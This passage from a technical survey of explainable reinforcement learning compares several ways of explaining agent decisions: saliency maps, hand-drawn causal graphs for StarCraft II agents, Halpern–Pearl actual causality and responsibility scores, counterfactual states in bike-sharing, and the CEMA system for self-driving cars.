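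However, the results depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other. In any case, passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, because nobody knows what the correct map would be.

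A more demanding test deletes the regions with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical images, warns that the results depend on the size of the deleted regions and on what replaces them. It also cites an earlier benchmark that retrained networks after each deletion, in which several saliency methods performed about as well as random rankings.

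### Tests on agents since 2025

Researchers can also test whether a saliency map predicts how well an agent will do when its surroundings change. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) studied ten Breakout agents trained with each of four learning algorithms. For each agent, they added up the saliency of the pixels in each game object and averaged the totals over a fixed set of frames. The bricks received about 60% of the total saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had low saliency, affected none of the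 agents.

This kind of experiment was missing from 43 of the 46 earlier claims, and here it supported what the saliency maps showed. The difference in saliency also appeared with three other ways of computing the maps. But the evidence comes from only one game, in which two algorithms failed and two didn't. DQN and QR-DQN also share other features, including a store of past experience that they replay during training, which could make them fragile for reasons that the maps don't capture.

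By contrast, the older paper *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared two robot-arm agents in the presence of a distracting object. The object was highly salient for one agent and barely salient for the other, yet both lost more than 70% of their performance.

Several tests concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) masks the highest-scoring parts of the image, or keeps only those parts, and lets the robot attempt the whole task. A region is necessary if masking it makes the robot fail, and nearly sufficient if the robot succeeds with little else visible. The method's own maps did best on the Meta-World tasks and clearly beat random masks on the LIBERO tasks. *VLA-Trace* (2026) tests attention maps the same way, masking the target object, the gripper,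 the robot's body or the background to see whether the robot needs what the map highlights. These masks are still distortions in Atrey and colleagues' sense, because they cover part of the picture without moving the objects on the table.

Stability is weaker evidence, because a map that never changed would get a perfect score. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) added noise to irrelevant parts of the image and compared the maps before and after. Its intervention-based maps had a similarity of 0.995, where 1 means identical, against 0.959 for attention maps. A third method, based on the size of the network's internal signals, reached 0.999.

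For agents built on language models, the input is a long record of instructions, tool results and the agent's notes. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) deletes one sentence at a time and measures the change in the probability that the model generates the same action, which is object masking applied to text. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that a single action can contain several decisions. One part of the record may explain why the agent chose a tool, and another may explain where it got the account number it entered. A single ranking mixes the two, so the auditor first states a question, and the method ranks the record for that question alone.

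## How does a causal graph answer "why this action and not another?"

Unlike SARFA, the action influence model of Madumal and colleagues can take account of a foil. It is a causal graph whose arrows are labelled with the agent's actions, and it answers a question by comparing what two actions lead to.

The reinforcement-learning agents are model-free, so they never learn the transition probabilities or the reward function. The researchers therefore had to build a separate model of what each action does.

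### A graph with actions on its arrows

Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train an army and attack. Supply depots raise the limit on the size of the army, and barracks train the soldiers. Madumal and colleagues describe the game with nine variables and four actions, and they drew the graph by hand:

| Action on the arrow | Causes | Effects |
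|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Build barracks | Workers | Barracks |
| Train offensive unit | Supply depots, barracks | Army size |
| Attack | Army size, army health, army location, enemy location | Enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed |

An arrow applies only when the agent takes the action on its label. For example, depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains a unit. An ordinary SCM has one equation per variable, but an action influence model has one for each combination of a variable and an action that influences it. The variables with no outgoing arrows are the reward variables, here the enemy units and buildings destroyed.

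The graph determines which variables go into each equation, and the agent's experience supplies the numbers. During training, the program stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It then draws random batches of stored steps and uses each step to update only the equations for the action taken. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for depots, which with linear regression is

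depots(t + 1) ≈ α + β · workers(t)

The researchers also tried decision trees and small neural networks, but found that linear regression was adequate in most cases.

### Following the chain to a reward

To answer "why build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the reward variables:

supply depots → army size → enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed

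A complete explanation lists every variable on this chain with its current value. In a large graph this could overwhelm the user, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which includes only the variable that the action changes, the reward variables, and the variables immediately before the rewards. The first is the immediate reason for the action. The others describe the goal, which psychologists have found to be the most important part of explaining an action. The variables before the rewards are needed because a reward is only a number and describes a goal poorly on its own.

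In the depot example the two explanations are the same, since army size comes immediately before the rewards. Suppose instead that the delivery robot calls a lift. The lift's arrival lets the robot reach the third floor, then the office, and then deliver the parcel. The minimally complete explanation of this chain leaves out the third floor. This rule does not depend on what the user already knows, although Madumal and colleagues mention that one could choose the intermediate steps on that basis.

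### Why not build barracks?

Now suppose the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program finds the causal chain for each action. Barracks also lead to a larger army and then to destroyed units and buildings, so the two chains differ only at the start. The program then compares the actual state with a counterfactual state in which building barracks would have been the better choice:

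| Variable | Actual state | Counterfactual state |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army size | 22 | 22 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

A minimally complete contrastive explanation includes only the differences between the two states, in line with Lipton's condition, and the reward variables. Here the difference is that one state has one depot and the other has three. A text template then produces the answer that building a depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The template omits both numbers, although "it has one depot, and with three it would have built barracks" would be more informative.

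This example doesn't follow from the paper's formal definition of the counterfactual state. The definition keeps the causes of the foil action at their current values and uses the equations to simulate the action's effects. Building barracks affects the number of barracks and the variables after it, so the number of barracks should change and the number of depots should stay at 1, but the reverse happens in the example. The example better fits the paper's informal description, in which the counterfactual state contains the "optimal" conditions for choosing the foil.

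The definition and the example address different questions. Simulating the effects of barracks shows the user what would happen in the game if the agent built them now. Changing the number of depots until barracks become the right choice shows when the agent would have acted differently, which depends on its policy, and the graph has no equation for the policy.

The source of the number 3 is also unclear. In the game, building a depot adds one to the existing number, but the equation for depots has only workers as an input. It can therefore only estimate how many depots the agent usually had after building one with a given number of workers. The 3 is probably such an estimate for 12 workers. If so, the answer means that the agent has fewer depots than usual for this stage of the game. That may be useful, but it relies on a correlation, since workers and depots both tend to accumulate as the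 game goes on.

### The same state as a saliency map

Suppose a feature-importance method scored the nine variables in this state and gave supply depots the highest score. The user would learn that the number of depots affected the choice, but not that depots allow a larger army, which helps to destroy the enemy's buildings. The method can't score the future army because it isn't part of the input. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) makes the same criticism of methods borrowed from image classification, which show what drives an agent to act but not what it expects the action to achieve.

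*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) calls an explanation reactive if it explains the current moment and proactive if it refers to later consequences. If someone asks why a car stopped, "a pedestrian appeared in front of it" is reactive, and "it would otherwise have hit the pedestrian" is proactive. The paper classifies saliency maps as reactive and action influence models as proactive.

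However, a saliency map can reveal things that a hand-drawn graph can't. The network that learned to brake when the dashboard light was on is an example. An engineer's graph would probably connect braking with the distance to pedestrians and the number of collisions but leave out the light, so the resulting explanation would be that the car brakes to avoid hitting people. A saliency map could highlight the light, because the map is computed from the network itself.

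### Naming the action that comes next

People often explain an action by what it makes possible. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up also led by Madumal, 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of their behaviour. After actions and features of the game, the most common element in these explanations was a reference to what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent wanted barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water that freezes, which enables someone to slip the next day.

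Explanations from the distal explanation model include this later action, which the paper calls the distal action. The model is also meant to correct a weakness of the first one. The paper acknowledges that the earlier equations describe the environment and not the policy, so they can show that an action was sensible but not what led the agent to choose it. The new model adds a decision tree, fitted to recorded states and actions, as a surrogate for the policy. To keep the tree readable, the researchers allow it only as many leaves as the agent has actions.

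To answer "why build a depot?", the program follows the tree to that action, collects the variables tested along the way, and discards any that aren't on the action's causal chain. In one example, the tree tested the army's size (4) and the number of barracks (1). Barracks aren't on the chain that starts with depots, so the answer includes only the army and the goal. The filter shortens the answer but removes a variable that the surrogate used to choose the action. If the agent also uses that variable, the answer omits part of the real reason.

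To answer "why not build barracks?", the program looks for a small change that would make the tree choose barracks. In the paper's example, the tree chooses a depot when the army has at most 5 units and there are more than 2 barracks. Lowering the number of barracks from the current 3 to 1.99 changes the tree's choice, so the answer contrasts those two values. In whole buildings, two or fewer would change the choice. This counterfactual concerns the choice itself, but the choice is the surrogate tree's and may differ from the agent's.

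A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. The answer includes the predicted action only if it is on the current action's causal chain. In the example, the agent trains a marine and the user again asks about barracks. The answer is that the army is smaller than the optimal 18 units, and that training a marine enables an attack, which serves the goal of destroying units and buildings. The first model's answer to the same question links more marines to destroyed buildings without mentioning an attack.

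However, the numbers in this example don't match. The program contrasts an army of 10 with one of 5, so the agent would have built barracks if its army had been smaller. But the printed answer suggests that the army was too small, and the paper doesn't explain where the 18 comes from. The word "enables" depends on the hand-drawn graph, because the recurrent network learns only which action tends to come next.

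A surrogate is unnecessary if the agent's real decision rules are readable. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) explains the decisions of robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams of checks and actions. In one example, a caregiver asks why a robot ended a memory exercise instead of repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. This describes the rules the robot runs but leaves out the purpose of ending the exercise.

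### The cost of drawing the graph

Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying the direction of causes by hand is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that one can test the assumptions against data. This is partly right for a game, because actions come before their effects, which rules out many reversed arrows. One can also find missing arrows by checking the game's records.

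A missing variable is harder to notice. The StarCraft II graph has no variable for minerals, which players spend on buildings, and barracks cost more minerals than depots. If the agent built a depot because it had too few minerals for barracks, the program would still explain the choice in terms of depots and destroyed buildings.

The distal paper used hand-drawn graphs for all six of its test domains and acknowledges that drawing them by hand may become infeasible in larger domains. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists the hand-crafted causal model as the method's shortcoming, and several later methods learn the graph from data.

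Using a separate equation for each action also requires a finite list of actions. Steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, and Madumal and colleagues report that their model could not accurately handle a simulated walking robot for this reason. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) reports that a 2023 extension by Yu and colleagues solved this problem by using neural networks to compute how much an action contributes to each arrow.

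Zhang and colleagues also object to putting actions on the arrows in games with many units. If a type of unit can only attack, the graph will always have an arrow from those units to the enemy's base, and a viewer could learn as much by watching the game. Their own graphs connect the numbers of each type of unit and leave out the actions. This may reveal more about strategy, but it makes a single action harder to explain.

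### Explanation or rationalisation?

Even a correct graph may have little to do with how the agent made its choice. The StarCraft II agent's network turns a state into an action, and nothing in its training requires it to predict the future size of its army. The consequences in the explanation come from the researchers' graph and equations. "It built a depot in order to destroy more buildings" may therefore be a rationalisation, a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. The first model would give the same explanation for an agent that planned ahead and one that had memorised a sequence of moves, if the equations were the same.

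The agent's value estimates can't always show which actions it expects to take, either. Yau and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent first goes up or down, for no reward, and then chooses between two further actions. The first action earns 2 and the second earns 1 if the agent went up, and the rewards are swapped if it went down. The best total is 2 on either route, so the starting state has a value of 2, and nobody can tell from that number which route the agent expects to take. The proof covers only tasks in which several policies are equally good.

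Their solution is to record the expected future during training. Whenever the agent updates Q(s, a), a second table H, called the belief map, receives a matching update:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) marks one visit to the current state and action, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest value there. H(s, a) therefore contains the expected number of later visits to each state and action, with more distant visits counting for less. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected count by its reward and adding the results always gives Q(s, a) exactly. This guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, which start with random weights.

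Belief maps can reveal mistakes that a model of the environment would not. One blackjack agent, which learned from a small, fixed set of past experience, stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust. A correct causal model of blackjack would contain the true odds, so it couldn't explain this behaviour. The map shows which futures produced the agent's value estimates, but the agent doesn't consult it when acting, so the map doesn't show that the agent thinks ahead.

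Some model-free agents do represent the consequences of their actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict how the agent would next step onto each square and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board.

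Bush and colleagues then altered the network's internal activity to make it represent a longer route than the agent would normally choose. The agent took the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% with random changes. When they did the same with the route of a box, the success rate was 56% to 81%. For this agent, an explanation that mentions where a box will end up can describe the real computation. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan like this.

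Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a broader result about agents that can pursue many different goals. Suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to n successive parts, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal every transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

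For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. An experimenter extracts the probabilities by repeatedly giving the agent a choice between two goals and observing which one it pursues, since a competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need to contain such a model.

This theorem doesn't support the StarCraft II explanations, because it assumes that the agent sees the whole state and accepts many goals, while the StarCraft II agent sees only part of the game and has one fixed reward. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan. To find out whether the StarCraft II agent builds depots because it predicts a larger army, researchers would have to look for that prediction inside the network and alter it, as Bush and colleagues did with a Sokoban-playing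 agent.

Madumal and colleagues respond to doubts about their equations by arguing that an approximate model can be "good enough" to explain particular decisions. They support this with a study of 120 people and a test of how well the equations predict the agent's next action. This is a reasonable reply to doubts about accuracy, since a user who learns that the agent needed more depots loses little if the right number was four instead of three. But it doesn't address the charge of rationalisation, because even a perfect model of StarCraft II would not be a model of the agent.

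A better defence is that training reinforces actions because of what follows them. "It builds depots because they help to destroy buildings" could then be a true account of how the policy developed, even if the network predicts nothing. In the same way, birds have wings because wings helped their ancestors to fly. Researchers could test this by training a new agent in a version of the game where depots don't raise the limit on army size. If the new agent built just as many depots, their effect on the army wouldn't explain why the original agent builds them.

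## Which features of the situation caused the agent's choice?

An action influence model explains an action by its consequences. Someone may instead want to know which features of the situation made the agent choose the action, and simple experiments can miss them. Suppose a self-driving car stops whenever there is a truck or a pedestrian in its lane, and now there are both. If we remove only one from the car's input, the car still stops for the other. Any method that changes one feature at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, as happened with the two sensors that could each stop a robot.

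### Testing a cause under altered circumstances

The definition of an actual cause by Halpern and Pearl solves this problem by allowing the but-for test to take place in altered circumstances, called contingencies. Write [Y ← y]φ for "φ would hold if someone set Y to y", and ¬φ for "φ does not hold". In the 2005 version, X = x is an actual cause of an event φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
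2. We can divide the model's variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find values x′ and w such that
   - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
   - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Condition 2(a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w. Condition 2(b) makes sure that the contingency isn't responsible for the difference. With X at its actual value, the event must still happen even if we undo part of the contingency or return other variables to their actual values. Condition 3 removes irrelevant details, such as the radio being on when the truck appeared.

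To test whether the truck is a cause, we let W be the pedestrian and set it to "absent". The car now stops if the truck is there and drives on if it isn't, so the truck is a cause. The pedestrian is also a cause, by the same argument with the roles swapped.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no answer into a degree of responsibility, which is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we must change before the event depends on X. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. The truck and the pedestrian each have a responsibility of 1/2, because we must change one other variable before either becomes decisive. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five votes must change before any single vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. Chockler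 (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility.

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. If the car stopped only when it detected both a truck and a pedestrian, removing either would change its choice, so each would have a responsibility of 1. Shapley values with an empty lane as the baseline wouldn't show whether one obstacle was enough, because each obstacle would get 1/2 either way.

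Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected responsibility given what someone knows. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet. If nobody knows which, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10, although one of them has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0. An engineer with an incomplete log could average responsibility in the same way. If the truck was certainly there and the pedestrian was there with probability 0.5, the truck's expected responsibility is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the pedestrian's is 0.25.

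### Three versions of the definition

The original 2001 definition lacked the requirement in 2(b) about subsets of W, so it counted some odd things as causes. Halpern describes a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading of the gun is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. Under the 2005 definition, it is not a cause.

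In 2015, Halpern restricted contingencies further, allowing variables to be held only at their actual values. This makes condition 2(b) unnecessary. It also changes the answer for the car, because holding the pedestrian at "present" never makes the truck decisive. The cause is now the truck and the pedestrian together, and each is only part of it. Halpern sees some merit in this, because the definition now distinguishes cases in which either factor is enough from cases in which both are necessary.

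The 2015 definition also excludes some causes that seem wrong. To adapt one of Halpern's examples, suppose a robot moves if at least two of its three sensors output the same direction. One outputs left and two output right, so it moves. Under the 2005 definition, the "left" output is a cause of the movement, because it would have been decisive if one of the other sensors had also output left. Under the 2015 definition, it isn't even part of a cause.

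All three versions depend on which variables are in the model. Suppose the car's program checks for trucks first and skips the pedestrian check if it finds one. In a model with a variable for each check, the truck is a cause of the stop and the pedestrian isn't, just as Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. But this program behaves exactly like one that always runs both checks, so an analyst who can only change the inputs and watch the car can't tell which program it runs, and therefore can't tell whether the pedestrian was a cause.

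These definitions also assume that the equations are deterministic. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, recommends putting any randomness into the exogenous variables. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, object that this limits what one can conclude when the system's own actions are noisy. In their version, a cause must raise the effect's probability while the relevant circumstances stay the same. In one example, a car with noisy controls tries to drive out of a valley. They identify one slow, early position as a cause of failure because the car fails by way of that position with probability 0.345 and without passing through it with probability 0.15.

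### Turning a planner into a causal model

Nashed, Goldman and colleagues apply the 2005 definition to MDPs. They use the two graphs described earlier, one for state features and one for the planner's computation. The first graph has no arrows between features.

One approach represents the question "why a and not a′?" as an event in which "the policy chooses a" is true and "the policy chooses a′" is false. But the agent takes only one action at a time, so the second statement follows from the first, and the choice of a′ doesn't affect the explanation. If someone asks why the robot slowed down instead of stopping, a change that makes it speed up would count as an answer. To answer the actual question, an analyst would have to count only the changes that make the robot stop.

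The graph for the planner's computation consists of the equations the planner solves to find the best policy. The discount factor is a background condition, since few people would want to hear that it was the reason for an action.

This graph can contain loops, but the Halpern–Pearl definition is normally used with graphs that have none. For example, if a robot can go from the corridor to the lift and back, the value of each place depends on the value of the other. Nashed and colleagues avoid loops by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon, and treating "the corridor after one step" and "the corridor after three steps" as separate states. The value of a state then depends only on values one step later, so the graph divides into layers, with arrows running only from each time step to the one before it. An algorithm can then look for causes one layer at a time.

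For an MDP with a finite horizon, the layered graph provably preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in the computation that selects the action. However, the search for causes requires a finite list of possible values for every reward and probability, so the causes it finds can depend on the range of those values and how the analyst rounds them. For tasks with no fixed end, the method is an approximation because it cuts the graph off after a chosen number of steps and deletes any arrows that run the wrong way. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, which can follow the same policy without solving the MDP's equations.

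### MeanRESP and its cost

For state features, Nashed and colleagues use a simpler algorithm called MeanRESP. It tests each possible set of features as follows:

1. Start without a contingency, so that the number of other features to change, β, is 0.
2. Go through every choice of β other features and every combination of values for them. Discard a combination if it, or any part of it, changes the action by itself.
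3. For each remaining combination, try all the alternative values of the suspected cause. Divide the number that change the action by the number of values the suspected cause can take.
4. Add up these fractions to get σ, count all the combinations from step 2 to get t, and compute the score ρ = σ / [t(1 + β)]. If ρ is zero, increase β by one and repeat.

For the truck, neither possible value changes the action when β = 0. When β = 1, there are two combinations to try, with and without the pedestrian. Without the pedestrian, one of the truck's two values changes the action, which gives a fraction of 1/2. With the pedestrian, neither does. The score is 0.5 / (2 × 2) = 1/8, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula gives 1/2. Their formula uses the contingency that requires the fewest changes, while MeanRESP averages over all contingencies of the same size.

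The scores also depend on how many values a feature can take. If a feature has m values, its highest possible score is (m − 1)/m. A yes-or-no feature that completely determines the action scores only 1/2, while a feature with six values can score up to 0.83, so it is risky to compare scores between features with different numbers of values. One published example gives a six-valued feature a score of 0.85, which is above this maximum, so the experiments probably used a slightly different calculation.

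In the worst case, the running time grows with 2²ⁿ times the number of possible combinations of feature values, where n is the number of features. The example robot in their paper has four features with 972 combinations, which gives about 250,000 steps. Twenty yes-or-no features would give about 10¹⁸ steps. The algorithm often stops much earlier, and one can also sample the contingencies or limit their size. The limit can't be zero, though, because the truck and the pedestrian would both score zero again. *Estimating Causal Responsibility for Explaining Autonomous Behavior* (Mahmud, Nashed and colleagues) studies such approximations, and *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) analyses their error rates.

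The example robot moves around a grid with four goals and must get repairs before it breaks down. In one scenario, it moves left when it is two steps from failure. The time to failure gets the highest score, ahead of the robot's position, because the robot would break down on the way if it went straight to the second goal.

Testing rewards as causes can reveal a badly designed objective. In two other scenarios, the robot is in the same place and again moves left, but a repair loses the robot 1 point in one and earns it 2 points in the other. When repairs lose points, the rewards for goals 1 and 3 are both causes of the move. When repairs earn points, only the reward for goal 3 is a cause, because the robot plans to get repairs over and over and will never visit goal 1. The list of causes doesn't include the repair reward, but the absence of goal 1 would alert an engineer to the problem.

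However, some tests on state features involve impossible situations. For example, when the robot moves up from an ordinary square, one cause is that the square is ordinary, because the robot would have got repairs if the square had been a repair station. But on a fixed map, the robot's position determines the type of square. The test changes the type but not the position, so it relies on the policy's response to a state the robot could never be in.

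### Effects that pass through other features

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, include the relationships between features in their scores. They start from a causal graph with arrows between features, from features to the action, and from one time step to the next. They then use records of the agent's behaviour to fit an equation for each variable:

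Vᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Vᵢ) + Uᵢ

Uᵢ stands for everything that the rest of the equation leaves out. To score a feature in a particular situation, they calculate every U from the recorded values and keep it fixed. They change the feature by a small amount δ, recalculate everything that depends on it, and divide the change in the action by δ:

wᵢ = |a′ − a| / δ

For example, suppose S₂ = 2S₁ + U₂ and the policy's output is A = S₁ + S₂². If S₁ is 1 and S₂ is 2.5, then U₂ is 0.5 and A is 7.25. Raising S₁ to 1.1 raises S₂ to 2.7 and A to 8.39, so S₁ gets a score of 11.4. With a method that left S₂ at 2.5, A would rise only to 7.35 and the score would be 1.

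Wang and colleagues identify the second calculation with saliency maps and call it associational, which is misleading because changing a policy's input and rerunning it is also an intervention. The two calculations answer different questions, as one of their experiments shows. A car has to reach an endpoint as fast as possible and stop there. Its policy accelerates until the remaining distance is small enough and then brakes, without using the distance from the start. Changing only the distance from the start therefore has no effect on its decision. In Wang and colleagues' graph, this distance determines the remaining distance, so both get the same peak score (0.502) when the car starts to brake. Equal scores are right if we want to know whether the car would have braked somewhere else, but not if we want to know whether it would have braked with a different odometer reading.

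The arrow's direction is also debatable. The two distances always add up to the length of the route, so they describe the same position in two ways and neither causes the other. If the arrow ran the other way, the distance from the start would score zero.

In a simulation of crop irrigation, the method can score rainfall, which isn't an input to the policy but affects humidity, which is an input. Wang and colleagues also report that the method scores humidity higher than a saliency map does, because humidity also affects irrigation through the crop's weight. But the equations in their appendix imply that this indirect effect is small. In the situation they describe, a unit of humidity changes irrigation by about 0.6 directly and by at most 0.03 through the crop's weight, if the earlier irrigation was between 0 and 1. A much larger difference between the two scores for humidity would suggest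 errors in the fitted equations.

Wang and colleagues measure the influence of earlier time steps by joining copies of the graph, one for each step, and tracing how a change at an earlier step affects the current action. In blackjack, recent actions had higher scores than older ones. The player's total and the dealer's card had about the same score at every earlier step, because a change in either usually carries through to the current step.

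Blackjack also shows a weakness of the method when the agent has only a few possible actions. Changing the player's total by one point rarely changes the decision to draw or stop, so the total usually scores zero, even though it is obviously important. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second score based on the change in the Q-value. They recommend it only as a supplement, because a feature can change the value of every action without affecting the choice, as the full battery does in the delivery robot example.

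The truck and the pedestrian would still both score zero, because the method changes one feature at a time and neither causes the other. A causal graph accounts for relationships between features, but contingencies are needed to handle features that could each produce the choice alone. MeanRESP uses contingencies but does not account for these relationships.

### The nearest state with a different choice

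Another approach is to look for a counterfactual state. Among the states in which the agent would choose differently, this is the one most similar to the actual state. For the car, it is an empty lane. Two features have to change to reach it, which matches the answer from the 2015 definition. If the model has no arrows between features, the smallest set of features that one can change to alter the action is always a cause under that definition.

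A counterfactual state is easy to understand but may be impossible to reach. In the braking example, the smallest change that makes the car brake earlier is a shorter remaining distance. If nothing else changes, the distance travelled and the remaining distance no longer add up to the length of the route. Wang and colleagues warn that ignoring causal relationships between features can produce such invalid states. A search that follows the causal graph would change both distances together.

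*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. An agent moved up to ten bikes at a time between five stations, using 38 features such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The researchers picked 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot and used four methods to look for counterfactual states. GANterfactual-RL generates a state directly with a neural network. The other three methods are versions of RACCER, which tries out sequences of actions in the simulator. RACCER-Rewind starts from an earlier state, and the other two versions start from the current one.

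| Method | Plausible states | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under 1 ms |
| RACCER | 100% | 31% | 191 s |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 s |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 s |

Gajcin and colleagues attribute the 82% to the network's failure to account for possible causal relationships between features. The true share of reachable states may be lower, because their plausibility test had only three rules, all about station capacity. A state with extra bikes that came from nowhere would pass if every station had room for them. The 100% scores are unsurprising, since RACCER is limited to states that the simulator can produce. The neural network is fast, but it first needed more than half a day of training.

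States that the agent can reach aren't necessarily good explanations. Even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and a user can't tell from a list of 12 differences which ones mattered. The researchers also accepted any change of action, so a state in which the agent moved six bikes instead of seven would count as a counterfactual. That state would be of little use to someone who wanted to know why the agent sent bikes to one station rather than another.

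## Can simulated alternatives replace a causal graph?

RACCER can find reachable counterfactual states without a causal graph because its simulator already contains the rules of the bike-sharing scheme. A similar approach could suit traffic, where many drivers react to one another. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for avoiding a fixed graph there. It is hard to include everything that matters and keep the graph understandable to a passenger. The graph may also grow too large to use, and someone may have to keep rebuilding it as the traffic changes. They add that earlier researchers had used SCMs only for simpler, single-agent tasks.

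The CEMA system (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) needs only a forward model, meaning a simulator or learned model that predicts how a situation unfolds.

### A hundred alternative futures

To explain an action by a self-driving car, CEMA goes through four steps:

1. Roll the recorded scene back to a moment before the action.
2. Simulate K = 100 futures from that moment. For each one, record the car's rewards, such as its travel time and whether it crashed, and whether it took the action (y = 1) or not (y = 0).
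3. Subtract the average rewards in the futures without the action from those in the futures with it. The largest difference gives the purpose of the action.
4. Describe the other vehicles' behaviour with yes-or-no features x, such as "slows down" or "turns right", and fit a logistic regression that predicts y from them:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ))

CEMA reports the features with the largest weights wᵢ as causes. This ranking follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick the causes that correlate best with the outcome across those alternatives.

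The forward model comes from a planner described in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020). The planner assumes that every other vehicle is driving to an unknown goal using manoeuvres from a fixed library. It uses each vehicle's movements so far to estimate how likely each goal is. For each simulated future, CEMA draws a goal and a path for every other vehicle. Some paths would otherwise almost never be drawn, so CEMA changes each probability θ to (θ + α)/(1 + dα), where d is the number of options and α is 0.1.

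CEMA rolls back to just before the action for the reward comparison, but to the start of the car's previous action for the regression, so that the other vehicles have time to behave differently. It separately analyses behaviour before and after the action starts, because the same behaviour can encourage the action at one time and discourage it at another.

### The lane change

In the main example, vehicle 1 cuts in front of the self-driving car and begins to slow down. A passenger sees on a display that the car is about to move to the left lane, and asks why. CEMA answers that the car will reach its destination sooner. When the passenger asks why, CEMA answers that vehicle 1 will be slower than the car, and then that vehicle 1 will decelerate and turn right. The passenger also asks what would have happened if vehicle 1 hadn't changed lanes earlier, and CEMA answers that the car would have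 gone straight.

CEMA gets the answer about time from the reward comparison and the answers about vehicle 1's speed and turn from the regression. It also accepts questions that name a foil, an alternative to what the car did. If the passenger asks why the car isn't going straight, CEMA compares the futures in which the car goes straight with those in which it changes lanes. The researchers entered these questions by hand in a structured form, so the example doesn't test whether CEMA can understand a passenger's own words.

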